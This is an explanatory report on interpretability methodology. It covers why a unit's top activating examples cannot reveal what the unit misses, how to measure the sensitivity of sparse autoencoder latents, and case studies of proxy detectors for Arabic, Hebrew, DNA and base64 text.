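# Testing whether a neural network unit responds to every instance of its concept

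## Why a unit's top examples cannot show what it misses

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing a very large number of intermediate values. Interpretability research tries to work out what those values represent, often one unit at a time. A unit is any part of a network that outputs a single number, called its activation, for each input. The simplest unit is a neuron, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also counts combinations of neurons and the components of certain add-on networks. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a unit inside one has an activation for every token. The unit is active on a token when its activation exceeds some threshold, often zero.

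When researchers say that a unit detects Arabic script, or bugs in computer code, they are proposing a concept for it, meaning a property of the input that its activations should track. The proposal can be wrong because the unit is active where the concept is absent, or because it is inactive where the concept is present. Researchers mostly study units by looking at inputs that activate them, which can reveal the first kind of error but not the second. To find these misses, they need a detector, meaning a procedure that decides whether the concept is present without using the unit's activation.

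### Where the labels come from

Neurons are the obvious units to study and often awkward ones, because many respond to several unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that rewrites the activations of the first. It takes the list of numbers **x** that the model computes at some layer for one token and approximates it as a sum:

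$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as **x**, and **b** is a constant. To compute each coefficient fᵢ(**x**), the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of **x**, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training penalises the gap between **x** and its reconstruction, and the total size of the coefficients. The second penalty makes the coefficients sparse, meaning that most of them are exactly zero on any given token. Each coefficient is a latent of the autoencoder (many papers say "feature"), and since it is one number per input, it is a unit.

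These dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. A typical latent is therefore inactive on almost every token. The paper treats inactivity as the "default condition" and activity as what needs explaining. This is a sensible use of a reader's attention, but it leaves unexamined the instances of a concept that a latent misses.

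Researchers name a latent by running the model over a large body of text, sorting the passages by how strongly they activate the latent, and reading the top of the list. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they displayed from the top 20. If the top passages all concern the Golden Gate Bridge, the latent is named the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Automated pipelines work the same way, but a language model reads the activating passages and writes the label.

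### What the strongest examples leave out

Every passage in a list of a unit's top examples is there because the unit was active on it. The list is therefore evidence about P(concept | active), the probability that the concept is present given that the unit is active, but not about P(active | concept), the probability that the unit is active given that the concept is present. An instance the unit misses has an activation at or near zero, so it ranks at the bottom with almost everything else in the dataset.

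The top examples do not even establish P(concept | active), since they include only the strongest activations. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also activates, more weakly, on other tourist attractions and similar bridges. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that naming a latent after its strongest examples "gives a false sense of security", because most of the text that activates this one has nothing to do with the bridge. The objection is fair, but it is easy to address by reading the weaker activations too. Templeton and colleagues did this by having a language model grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four latents. However, reading even all of a unit's activations cannot reveal what it misses, because the passages it misses do not activate it.

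A coherent list is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, from each of four bodies of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia opened with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Someone who saw only the Quora list would have had no sign of the other two patterns. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for neurons, 82 per cent of the lists for directions picked at random, and 14 per cent of random sets of sentences.

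Top examples typically fail to reveal when a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active on only the first three. On those three images alone, "animal" and "pet" both fit perfectly, although the unit is inactive on half of the animals. They then tested real units with known concepts, randomly marking extra inputs as positive until about twice as many inputs carried the concept label as should have. A score computed only from the active inputs did not fall for any of the units.

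### The four counts

Suppose a text of 1,000,000 tokens contains 1,000 tokens with the concept. The unit is active on 600 of these and on 200 tokens without the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Unit inactive | 400 | 998,800 | 999,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of concept instances on which the unit is active, here 600 out of 1,000, or 0.60. Precision is the share of the unit's activations in which the concept is present, here 600 out of 800, or 0.75. The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without the concept on which the unit is active, here 200 out of 999,000, or about 0.0002. Prevalence is the share of all inputs that contain the concept, here 0.001.

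Precision needs only the row of active tokens. Sensitivity needs the column of tokens with the concept, and 400 of those lie outside that row. Bayes' rule shows exactly which piece of information is missing:

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept}) = \frac{P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) \times P(\text{active})}{P(\text{concept})} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.0008}{0.001} = 0.60$$

Reading a fair sample of the active tokens gives an estimate of precision, 0.75, and counting the active tokens gives the fraction of tokens that are active, 0.0008. The denominator is the prevalence of the concept, which cannot be calculated from the unit's activations. If the same text had contained 1,800 instances, with the additional 800 all on tokens where the unit is inactive, sensitivity would drop to one third. Precision would stay at 0.75, and the twenty strongest examples would be the same passages, all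 clear instances of the concept.

Misses can be so rare that reading some random inactive tokens alongside the top examples is unlikely to reveal one. In the running example, only one inactive token in about 2,500 is a miss, so a person who checked 100 of them would have a 4 per cent chance of finding any. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found the same weakness in an automated score for labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If a neuron is active on "2000" and never on "2001", the label "years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong, but its score will almost always be perfect, because "2001" is so unlikely to appear in five random excerpts.

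All four counts depend on choices the person measuring makes. A higher threshold for "active" can lower sensitivity but never increase it, and usually increases precision. Counting a passage as active if any of its tokens is active gives different figures from counting individual tokens. A figure measured on Wikipedia may not hold for novels, as the example of neuron 221 should show.

### One quantity under several names

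Papers use the same terms for different quantities, and "specificity" causes the most confusion. In medical testing, it is the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent here would be the share of concept-free tokens on which the unit is inactive. SAE papers usually mean something else. *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (Turner, Jermyn and Batson, 2024) defines specificity as the likelihood that a concept is present given that the detector (the latent itself) fires, which is precision. Bricken and colleagues use the word in the same way.

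The two meanings of specificity give very different values when a concept is rare. In the running example, medical specificity is 0.9998 and precision is 0.75. If the unit were active on 2,000 wrong tokens instead of 200, medical specificity would still be 0.998, but precision would fall to 0.23.

Some work on neuron explanations swaps the meanings of "precision" and "recall". If we treat the unit as a classifier, the concept is the truth and the activation is the prediction. Huang and colleagues instead treat the label as a prediction about the unit, and the unit's activity as the truth. If a token has the concept but the unit is inactive, they count a false positive for the label rather than a false negative for the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues also use the reversed framing, and rightly call the choice arbitrary. Under this framing, when they say that rating top examples measures "recall",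 they mean P(concept | active).

| Quantity | Running example | Medical testing | SAE papers | Huang and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(active given concept) | 0.60 | sensitivity | sensitivity | precision |
| P(concept given active) | 0.75 | positive predictive value | specificity | recall |
| P(inactive given no concept) | 0.9998 | specificity | rarely reported | rarely reported |

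### What a miss costs

SAE research put precision first because Bricken and colleagues worried mainly about units that mix unrelated concepts. High precision rules this out, since a unit that is active almost only in one rare context cannot be such a mixture. But it does not establish how much of the concept the unit covers, and the evidence on that is uneven.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the automated measure. In this report's terms, average sensitivity was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Another language model wrote the sentences used to test sensitivity, so the mix of instances was artificial and sensitivity in ordinary text may differ.

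Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) reported better results for latents in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. Of 1,347 latents that scored well on a standard interpretability test, only 82 were active on no more than half of new passages resembling their own top examples, and 23 on no more than a fifth. This test is lenient, though, because it leaves out instances of the concept that look nothing like the top examples. Turner and colleagues instead searched ordinary text for the concepts named in the published labels of the well-known latents from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and found that these latents mostly failed to respond. For example, the latent for brain sciences was inactive throughout a passage on how scar tissue inhibits the growth of axons.

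When sensitivity is low, people who rely on the label will overestimate how much of the concept the unit responds to. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent for harmful requests. Tracing its role in the model can show how the model processes harmful requests in general if the latent is active on all of them. But if it is active on only a fraction, the tracing explains only how the model processes that fraction, and people can't tell this from the label.

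When a unit misses many instances of its concept, its inactivity is also poor evidence that the concept is absent. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for the activation of a particular latent as one use of a good decomposition. In the running example, such a monitor would miss 400 of 1,000 instances. The odds that a token contains the concept are 1 to 999 before checking the unit, and about 1 to 2,500 if the unit is inactive. Inactivity therefore cuts the odds by a factor of only 2.5, while inactivity in a unit with a sensitivity of 0.99 would cut them by a factor of about 100.

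A model may still represent a concept when one of its units has low sensitivity to it. Sensitivity is measured for one unit and one concept, so a low value may mean only that someone chose the wrong concept for that unit. For example, the unit for pets has a sensitivity of 0.5 to animals and 1 to pets. Alternatively, other units may be active on the missed instances, as in feature absorption, where a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some instances.

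### How to count the misses

The first step in remedying this is to build a detector of the concept that doesn't use the unit. For Arabic script, the detector can be a rule about characters, which Bricken and colleagues turned into a likelihood ratio. For vaguer concepts, it may have to be human labels or a language model's judgement. A detector that relies on the unit, even indirectly, will tend to miss the same instances the unit misses and make the unit look better than it is.

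The next step is to run the detector and the unit over the same data. The data must include inputs that nobody selected for their activations, and instances of the concept should occur in roughly their natural variety. Turner and colleagues say that measuring sensitivity requires such data. Templeton and colleagues reported precision in detail but left sensitivity largely to future work because they saw no unbiased way to generate text about a concept.

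The next step is to compare the two, token by token or passage by passage. The simplest way is to fill in the four cells of the table. One can also compare the whole distribution of activations with and without the concept, or reduce the match to a single number such as a correlation. The cell that top examples could never fill now holds 400 tokens, which someone can read to look for what they have in common.

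## How a computed proxy scores a string

Bricken and colleagues built detectors for four concepts: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, which is a way of writing binary data, such as an image attached to an email, with 64 ordinary characters. Each detector is a computed proxy, meaning that a formula calculates it from the characters or tokens of the text. It takes a string *s* of one or more consecutive tokens and returns

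$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of *s* in text that has the concept, and the denominator is its probability in the whole dataset. The score is positive if the string is more likely in text with the concept than overall, and negative if it is less likely. The logarithm is natural, so the score is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

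By Bayes' rule, the same ratio equals P(concept | s) / P(concept). The score therefore measures how far the string raises the probability of the concept above its prevalence. A string can have a positive score even when the concept is probably absent. If one token in a thousand has the concept, a string with a score of 2 raises the probability only to about 0.7 per cent.

### Why a likelihood ratio

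A yes-or-no detector is enough to count misses, but Bricken and colleagues chose a graded score because of how latents affect a model's output. A language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. In the one-layer model they studied, doubling a latent's activation approximately doubles the amount it adds to each logit. Activations therefore work on a logarithmic scale, and the team's intuition was that training would push latents to track log-likelihoods.

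They did not test this intuition separately, but a later theorem gives it some support. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) model text as generated by hidden concepts and ask what a network trained to predict the next token must represent. Under their assumptions, the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits is approximately a weighted mixture of terms log P(concept | text so far). Each term differs from the score above only by a constant, log P(concept). However, the theorem assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts are present, and it describes the whole list of numbers rather than any single latent.

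The intuition matters for measures such as correlation, which compare the size of the activation with the size of the score. Sensitivity depends only on where the cutoffs for the activation and the score are set. Zero is a natural cutoff for the score because it separates strings that are evidence for the concept from strings that are evidence against it.

### Estimating the probabilities

To estimate the denominator, Bricken and colleagues multiplied together the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string:

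$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

This unigram estimate ignores order and context, so "York New" gets the same probability as "New York", and any string whose tokens tend to occur together gets a probability that is much too low.

For base64, the numerator is the probability of the string if its characters are chosen independently at random, so it is the product of the characters' probabilities. Each of the 64 allowed characters (the upper- and lower-case letters, the digits, + and /) has probability 1/64, and any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰. Using 10⁻¹⁰ instead of zero keeps the logarithm finite, though one forbidden character still lowers the numerator's logarithm by 23 nats. For DNA, each of the letters A, T, C and G has probability 1/4. The paper reports that this approach also helped with hexadecimal and binary strings, but it does not use those proxies.

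### Strings that end at the current token

A unit has an activation for every token, so the proxy needs a score for every token too. The text before a token can affect the activation. An Arabic latent, for example, might be more active towards the end of a long Arabic passage. Bricken and colleagues therefore scored the different strings ending with the current token and kept the highest score. They left out later text because it can't affect the activation in a left-to-right model.

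For DNA and base64, the score of a string is the sum of one contribution per token. A token's contribution *c* is the log-probability of its characters under the concept minus the log of its overall frequency. The highest total over all strings ending at token *n* is then

$$M_n = c_n + \max(0,\, M_{n-1})$$

In other words, the calculation carries the previous total forward if it is positive and starts afresh if it is not.

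The DNA proxy needs one more rule because some tokens that could be DNA are also ordinary text. "CAT", for example, could be three nucleotides or a word. The proxy therefore uses only groups of at least two tokens, which changes the score at token *n* to cₙ + Mₙ₋₁.

Suppose a text contains the word "sequence" followed by "CATGGCTTA" in quotation marks, and the tokeniser splits the quoted part into the five tokens below. The token frequencies and the value of 10⁻¹⁰ for characters other than A, C, G and T are assumed for this example.

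| Token | Assumed frequency | Contribution (nats) | Score at this token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| opening quotation mark | 10⁻² | −18.4 | far below zero |
| CAT | 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 | −11.1 |
| GGC | 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| TTA | 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 | 26.7 |
| closing quotation mark | 10⁻² | −18.4 | 8.2 |

At TTA, the best string is the full nine letters. Under the DNA hypothesis its probability is (1/4)⁹, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The unigram estimate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁷. The ratio is 3.8 × 10¹¹, and its natural logarithm is 26.7.

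On its own, CAT would score 7.4 wherever it appeared, including in a headline about a cat. The two-token rule also counts the quotation mark before it, which lowers the score to −11.1. A low score would be right for the headline, but it is an error here, where CAT starts a DNA sequence. The closing quotation mark has the opposite error, because the total built up over the sequence is large enough to keep its score positive. A longer sequence would build up a larger total and keep the score positive further into the following text, unless the strings were capped in length.

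The size of the score is also hard to take literally. If both probabilities were correct, the ratio could never exceed 1/P(DNA), because P(DNA | s) cannot exceed 1. A ratio of 3.8 × 10¹¹ would then mean that DNA makes up at most one part in 380 billion of the dataset. The error comes from the unigram estimate, which gives GGC the same probability after CAT as in the middle of a novel. Bricken and colleagues found that the DNA scores fell into two well-separated groups, and they kept only the sign of each score, which avoids the problem.

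### Arabic and Hebrew

A random string of equally likely letters would be a poor model of Arabic, in which some letters are far more common than others. But it is easy for a computer to recognise an Arabic letter. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, divides those numbers into ranges called blocks, and Arabic script has blocks of its own, including U+0600–U+06FF and U+0750–U+077F. Bricken and colleagues therefore estimated the probability of the script given the string, and used Bayes' rule to turn it round:

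$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\, P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The proxy sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character of the string s is in an Arabic Unicode block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Applying the same test to a random sample of the dataset gives an estimate of P(Arabic). The Hebrew proxy works the same way, using Hebrew blocks.

Putting this into the score cancels P(s), so the unigram estimate no longer matters:

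$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

For a wholly Arabic string, the ratio is 1/P(Arabic). Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, so the score is log(1/0.0013), or about 6.6 nats, however long or common the string is. A string containing any other character scores log(10⁻¹⁰/0.0013), or about −16.4 nats. Scores almost never fall between these two values, so the proxy is a yes-or-no rule written as a likelihood ratio. The 6.6 reflects only how rare Arabic script is in this dataset. A script that made up 0.01 per cent of the tokens would score 9.2, though its letters would be no easier to recognise.

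Taking the maximum over strings matters less here than for DNA. It lets an Arabic token that follows an English word score 6.6, since the string containing only that token is one of the candidates. It does not raise the score of a space between two Arabic words, because every string that ends at the space includes the space, which is outside the Arabic blocks. Punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts is also outside those blocks.

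### Tokens that hold part of a character

Some tokens do not contain a whole character, so they cannot be looked up in a block. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, stores each character as one to four bytes. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues explain in *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) that many tokenisers build their vocabularies from the 256 possible bytes, so they can represent any text but can also split a character between tokens. One tokeniser they examined splits the first letter of the Sanskrit *Rigveda* into two tokens, one with two of its bytes and the other with the third. In Bricken and colleagues' model, the Arabic letter ث becomes two tokens, one for each of its bytes, \xd8 and \xab.

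For a string of one such token, Bricken and colleagues sampled random occurrences of the token and used the fraction that came from Arabic script as P(Arabic | s). These fractions are the only source of intermediate scores. In UTF-8, \xd8 begins only characters in the main Arabic block, so its score is close to 6.6. The byte \xab can complete characters in many scripts. If we assume that 5 per cent of its occurrences are in Arabic, it would score 3.6 alone. After \xd8 it would score 6.6, because the two tokens together make a complete Arabic letter.

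This makes zero a lenient cutoff. A partial character scores above zero if more than 0.13 per cent of its occurrences are in Arabic, so \xab would count as Arabic even when it ended a Korean character. A cutoff of 6 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about one half, would prevent this without losing any complete Arabic letters.

Such a detector also has to join the bytes of neighbouring tokens before looking for characters. Firestone and colleagues prove that decoding tokens one at a time can give a different result from decoding them together. Software usually turns an incomplete character into a replacement symbol, which is not in any Arabic block, so a detector that decoded each token separately would miss every letter the tokeniser had split.

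### Why base64 scores are graded

Every English letter is also a base64 character, so almost any English word could occur in a base64 string. English words and typical base64 tokens differ in how common they are outside base64 strings. The scores below are for single tokens and again use assumed frequencies.

| Token | Probability as random base64 | Assumed frequency | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
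| the | (1/64)³ | 10⁻² | −7.9 |
| fr | (1/64)² | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 |
| zf | (1/64)² | 10⁻⁷ | 7.8 |

Bricken and colleagues give "fr" as an example of an ambiguous token, since it is plausible in base64 and also a common abbreviation for French. The scores have no natural gap between tokens like "the" and tokens like "zf", whereas a complete character is either in an Arabic block or outside it.

The formula can also give high scores to unusual text that isn't base64. With the frequencies assumed earlier, the DNA string CATGGCTTA has a base64 score of 1.7, because base64 allows all its letters and its tokens are rare in ordinary text. Hexadecimal strings score highly for the same reason, which affects the results for the base64 latent. Real base64 also isn't random. For example, the string "ICAgICAg" encodes six spaces and would be common in encoded text files.

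### Plainer rules

For a concept like Arabic script, a much simpler rule that marks a token if its characters fall in the right Unicode range gives nearly the same answers. The choice of range still needs care. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) warns that treating blocks as scripts generally gives poor results, and recommends a separate property that lists the scripts in which each character occurs. In one of its examples, a search for characters whose main script is Arabic misses the Arabic comma, because other scripts also use it. Adding all shared characters brings in thousands of unrelated symbols. Bricken and colleagues' rule includes the comma because it lies in the main Arabic block. Fixed ranges are also better for an experiment that others should be able to repeat, because the Consortium sometimes revises the script properties from one version of Unicode to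 the next.

A regular expression, a pattern used to search text, could similarly replace the DNA proxy. A pattern for six or more letters in a row from A, T, C and G would match CATGGCTTA, including its first token, and stop at the closing quotation mark. A regular expression would not work for base64, because a pattern that allows all 64 characters also matches ordinary English words. The likelihood ratio is more useful there because it accounts for how common each token is elsewhere.

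Later studies have mostly used plain rules. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran several hundred automated tests on neurons, with labels such as whether a token is all capitals or contains a digit. A rule can also use earlier tokens. One neuron in the study is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for three latents whose concepts depend on context. One latent responds when the text so far suggests that "board" comes next, as when "black" appears again after an earlier "blackboard". Their rule marks a token if "board" followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. For a latent active in questions beginning with "Which", they marked the ten tokens after that word, stopping early at punctuation.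 For a latent active in text about pets, they listed words such as "dog" and "canine" and marked every token after any of them. They call the "Which" and pet rules crude. The pet rule, for example, would keep marking tokens after the text changed subject, and would miss a page about an animal not on the list.

### What keeps a proxy independent

A detector can reveal a unit's misses only if its scores do not depend on where the unit is active. Bricken and colleagues' proxies meet this condition because every score can be calculated from the text, the token frequencies and a list of characters, without running the model. The proxies divide the text into the same tokens as the model, but that division contains no information about the unit's activations.

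Researchers usually get the idea for a concept, such as "Arabic script", from reading the unit's top examples. This is harmless if the concept's boundaries come from somewhere else, as they do for Arabic, where Unicode defines them. It becomes a problem if researchers adjust the boundaries afterwards. A researcher who noticed that a latent was inactive on certain Arabic letters and removed them from the list would increase the latent's measured sensitivity without learning anything new about it.

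For the same reason, a rule that looks formal can still depend on the latent it is meant to test. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes latents in a language modelled on regular expressions, with patterns that match an exact string or any word from a field such as colours. A language model writes each description after reading the ten examples that most activate the latent. If all ten mention red or blue, the description may cover only those two colours, and a latent that misses every other colour would then appear to have perfect sensitivity. Such a description can still supply the hypothesis, but to test it for misses, someone has to decide what counts as a colour without looking at the latent.

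### Concepts out of reach

Bricken and colleagues say they picked these latents because they were easy to analyse, and that simple proxies would be difficult to define for most of the others. Their example is text about fantasy games. No range of characters identifies it, and words like "dragon", "level" and "character" are common in other kinds of writing. Templeton and colleagues had the same problem with the more abstract latents of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they asked a language model to rate the text instead.

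The likelihood ratio would still make sense for fantasy games. Someone could collect a large body of writing about them, count how often each token occurs in it, and use those frequencies in the numerator. But no formula can supply that collection, because someone has to read the texts and decide which are about fantasy games.

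## What the Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew tests found

Bricken and colleagues used their four proxies in case studies that became the starting point for later work on sensitivity. They trained a small model, which has a single layer with 512 neurons, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations of those neurons using 4,096 latents. They call this dictionary A/1, so A/1/3450 is its latent number 3,450.

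The four latents are a favourable sample, because the team picked them for ease of analysis and, for each concept, mainly studied the latent that was most active on it. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how sensitive a typical latent is, even in this model. They are more useful for understanding how a latent with a clear label can miss instances of its concept.

For each latent, the team drew a histogram of its activations and coloured it by proxy score to show how much of each activation range falls on text with the concept. They also read random examples from several ranges and calculated the Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy, using 40 million tokens for Arabic. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

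The researchers repeated the training on a second model that differed only in its random starting values, then searched the second model's dictionary for the closest match to each latent from the first.

| Concept | Main latent | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with match in second model | Other latents active on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | 0.92 | none devoted to it |
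| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | 0.91 | A/1/3134, A/1/3399, A/1/1466 |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | 0.92 | A/1/1016 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | 0.85 | A/1/2364, A/1/1544 |

Every latent correlates more strongly with its counterpart in the second model than with its proxy, and for base64 the difference is very large. If a latent's misses were accidents of training, its counterpart would miss different instances and the two would correlate poorly. The high correlations suggest that both latents miss mostly the same instances, so the misses should have identifiable causes. Part of the difference arises because two latents' activations can also match in strength, whereas the proxy only records yes or no.

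### Arabic script

Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which A/1/3450 was active. The Arabic share was 25 per cent where the latent was barely active and 98 per cent where its activation was above 5. Some of the remaining tokens were probably spaces and shared punctuation inside Arabic passages, which the proxy counts as non-Arabic.

The figures of 81, 25 and 98 per cent all measure precision. To study the misses, Bricken and colleagues looked at Arabic tokens on which the latent A/1/3450 was inactive. Their random examples included five instances of the prefix ال, or "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another latent specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, was active on all five. Five is a small number, but "al-" is so common in Arabic that this one gap could account for a large share of the misses.

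Another gap comes from letters such as ث, which the tokeniser splits into two tokens. A/1/3450 is typically active only on the second token, and A/1/3399 is active on the first. A/1/3450's sensitivity to these letters can't be much above one half if we count tokens, but it could be 1 if we count letters, because one active token per letter is then enough. Counting letters is better for testing whether the latent responds to Arabic letters, and counting tokens is better for predicting its activation on each token.

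Having different latents respond to different tokens makes sense given how latents affect the model's output. In a one-layer model, each latent raises and lowers the probabilities of a fixed set of next tokens. A/1/3450 raises those of Arabic characters and of the bytes \xd8 and \xd9, which often begin an Arabic character. These predictions are good after a complete character but bad after \xd8, because the next token has to be a byte that finishes the character, and a different latent can raise the probabilities of those bytes.

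Turner, Jermyn and Batson returned to this example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They called the Arabic latents a complementary "family" whose members respond to slightly different situations within one topic. After their own tests on a much larger model, they concluded that one latent's sensitivity does not show how well the whole autoencoder captures a concept.

Some of the apparent misses may be labeling errors. The correlation of 0.74 uses the lenient cutoff of zero, which counts some bytes from other scripts as Arabic. The latent should be inactive on those bytes, but they would still lower the correlation. Bricken and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens.

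### DNA

A/1/2937 is active on long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences. At lower activations the proxy was often negative, so the team collected random examples at four levels of activation, including zero, and read those on which the latent and the proxy disagreed.

In all but two of these disagreements, the latent indicated a real DNA sequence that the proxy missed because it accepts only the four DNA letters. For example, some texts print sequences in groups of three letters, as in "TGG AGT", and the space makes the proxy negative. Punctuation and missing bases have the same effect. The latent was also active on the characters '- in 5'-TCT, where 5' marks one end of a DNA strand. Those characters are not DNA themselves but come just before it, and the model got worse at predicting the sequence that followed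 when the team switched the latent off.

The proxy is therefore less sensitive to DNA than the latent it is meant to test, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. When the latent is active on a spaced sequence, the correct activation is counted as a false alarm, which makes precision look too low. If the latent is inactive on a spaced sequence, the miss isn't counted because the proxy never marked the sequence as DNA, so a sensitivity calculated with this proxy would cover only unbroken sequences.

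The DNA latent also missed some real DNA. In the one case the paper describes where the proxy was positive and the latent was inactive, the text was DNA, and the latent became active on the next token. More generally, the latent may be inactive on the first few tokens of a DNA sequence, although by the end of a long sequence it is the only active latent. No other latent in the dictionary is specific to DNA, so there is no obvious candidate for one that responds to those first tokens.

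The late start matters more for short sequences. Missing the first two tokens loses 1 per cent of a 200-token sequence but half of a four-token one. Long sequences contribute most of the tokens, so sensitivity per token could be high even if the latent did badly on the short sequences that biologists quote in running text. Some delay is also unavoidable, since a left-to-right model processes "CAT" without access to any nucleotides that follow. The proxy's two-token rule partly allows for this at the first token, but not at the second or third.

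### Base64

The correlation for base64 is by far the lowest, at 0.38, although Bricken and colleagues judged from the histogram and the random examples that A/1/2357 is quite specific to base64. They believe the correlation is low mostly because the proxy is inaccurate. The proxy is positive on hexadecimal strings, which are made of digits and the letters A to F, but the model has a separate latent for hexadecimal, A/1/3817. The proxy therefore counts hexadecimal tokens as base64, and the correlation falls when A/1/2357 doesn't respond to them.

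This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The team had also tried a hexadecimal proxy, so they could fairly easily have used it to remove hexadecimal strings and then recalculated the correlation. The latent does miss real base64, but without that figure nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the latent and how much from the proxy.

Many of the misses are single digits, on which A/1/2364 is active instead. This is again because the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token. It would split "Bq89mp" into Bq, 89 and mp, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit. The two latents predict largely the same tokens, but A/1/2364 gives digits much lower weight.

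There could be many of these misses. In a random base64 string, about 11 per cent of the characters are digits with no digit on either side. If tokens made of letters are two characters long on average, these isolated digits make up roughly one token in five. A latent that was active on every other token would then have a sensitivity of about 0.8.

The third base64 latent, A/1/1544, was harder to explain because it had no obvious rule. Its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces, provided the clue. Base64 can encode any kind of file, and this latent seems to respond to strings that encode plain text. When the researchers decoded the top examples for all three latents, only those for A/1/1544 contained stretches of readable characters.

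Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary of only 512 latents on the same model. Its one base64 latent, A/0/45, seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The three base64 latents in the larger dictionary seem to cover the same tokens between them. So the sensitivity of "the base64 latent" depends partly on how many latents the autoencoder has, an effect called feature splitting.

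### Hebrew script

A/1/416 has high precision when strongly active, but it also responds weakly to some other text, especially other non-Latin scripts. Many of its strong activations outside the Hebrew blocks fall on spaces and punctuation, as in the Arabic test.

The Hebrew latent's correlation with the proxy is 0.55. Bricken and colleagues suggest that it misses some Hebrew tokens because another latent, A/1/1016, is active on the byte \xd7 and predicts the bytes that can complete a Hebrew character. Most characters in the main Hebrew block begin with this byte. If the tokeniser split every Hebrew letter in two, half of the tokens in a Hebrew word would be \xd7, and a latent active only on the other half would have a sensitivity of 0.5.

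The explanation would be easy to check by counting the tokens that both latents miss. The paper does not report this count for Hebrew or for the Arabic and base64 families. Its examples show that complementary latents cover some of the misses, but not what fraction.

### How to read a disagreement

The case studies suggest a general procedure for finding whether the unit or the proxy is wrong when they disagree. A researcher collects the tokens on which exactly one of them is positive and reads a random sample in context. For each token, the researcher decides whether the concept is present, preferably without knowing which of the two was positive. If no answer seems right, the definition of the concept is usually too imprecise.

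| Disagreement | Example | At fault |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy positive, unit inactive | "al-" in Arabic text | unit |
| Proxy positive, unit inactive | hexadecimal string that scores as base64 | proxy |
| Proxy positive, unit inactive | second token of a DNA sequence | definition: must the text so far make the concept clear? |
| Unit active, proxy negative | Hebrew latent weakly active on another script | unit |
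| Unit active, proxy negative | "TGG AGT" with its space | proxy |
| Unit active, proxy negative | the characters before TCT in 5'-TCT | definition: is this DNA, or does DNA come next? |

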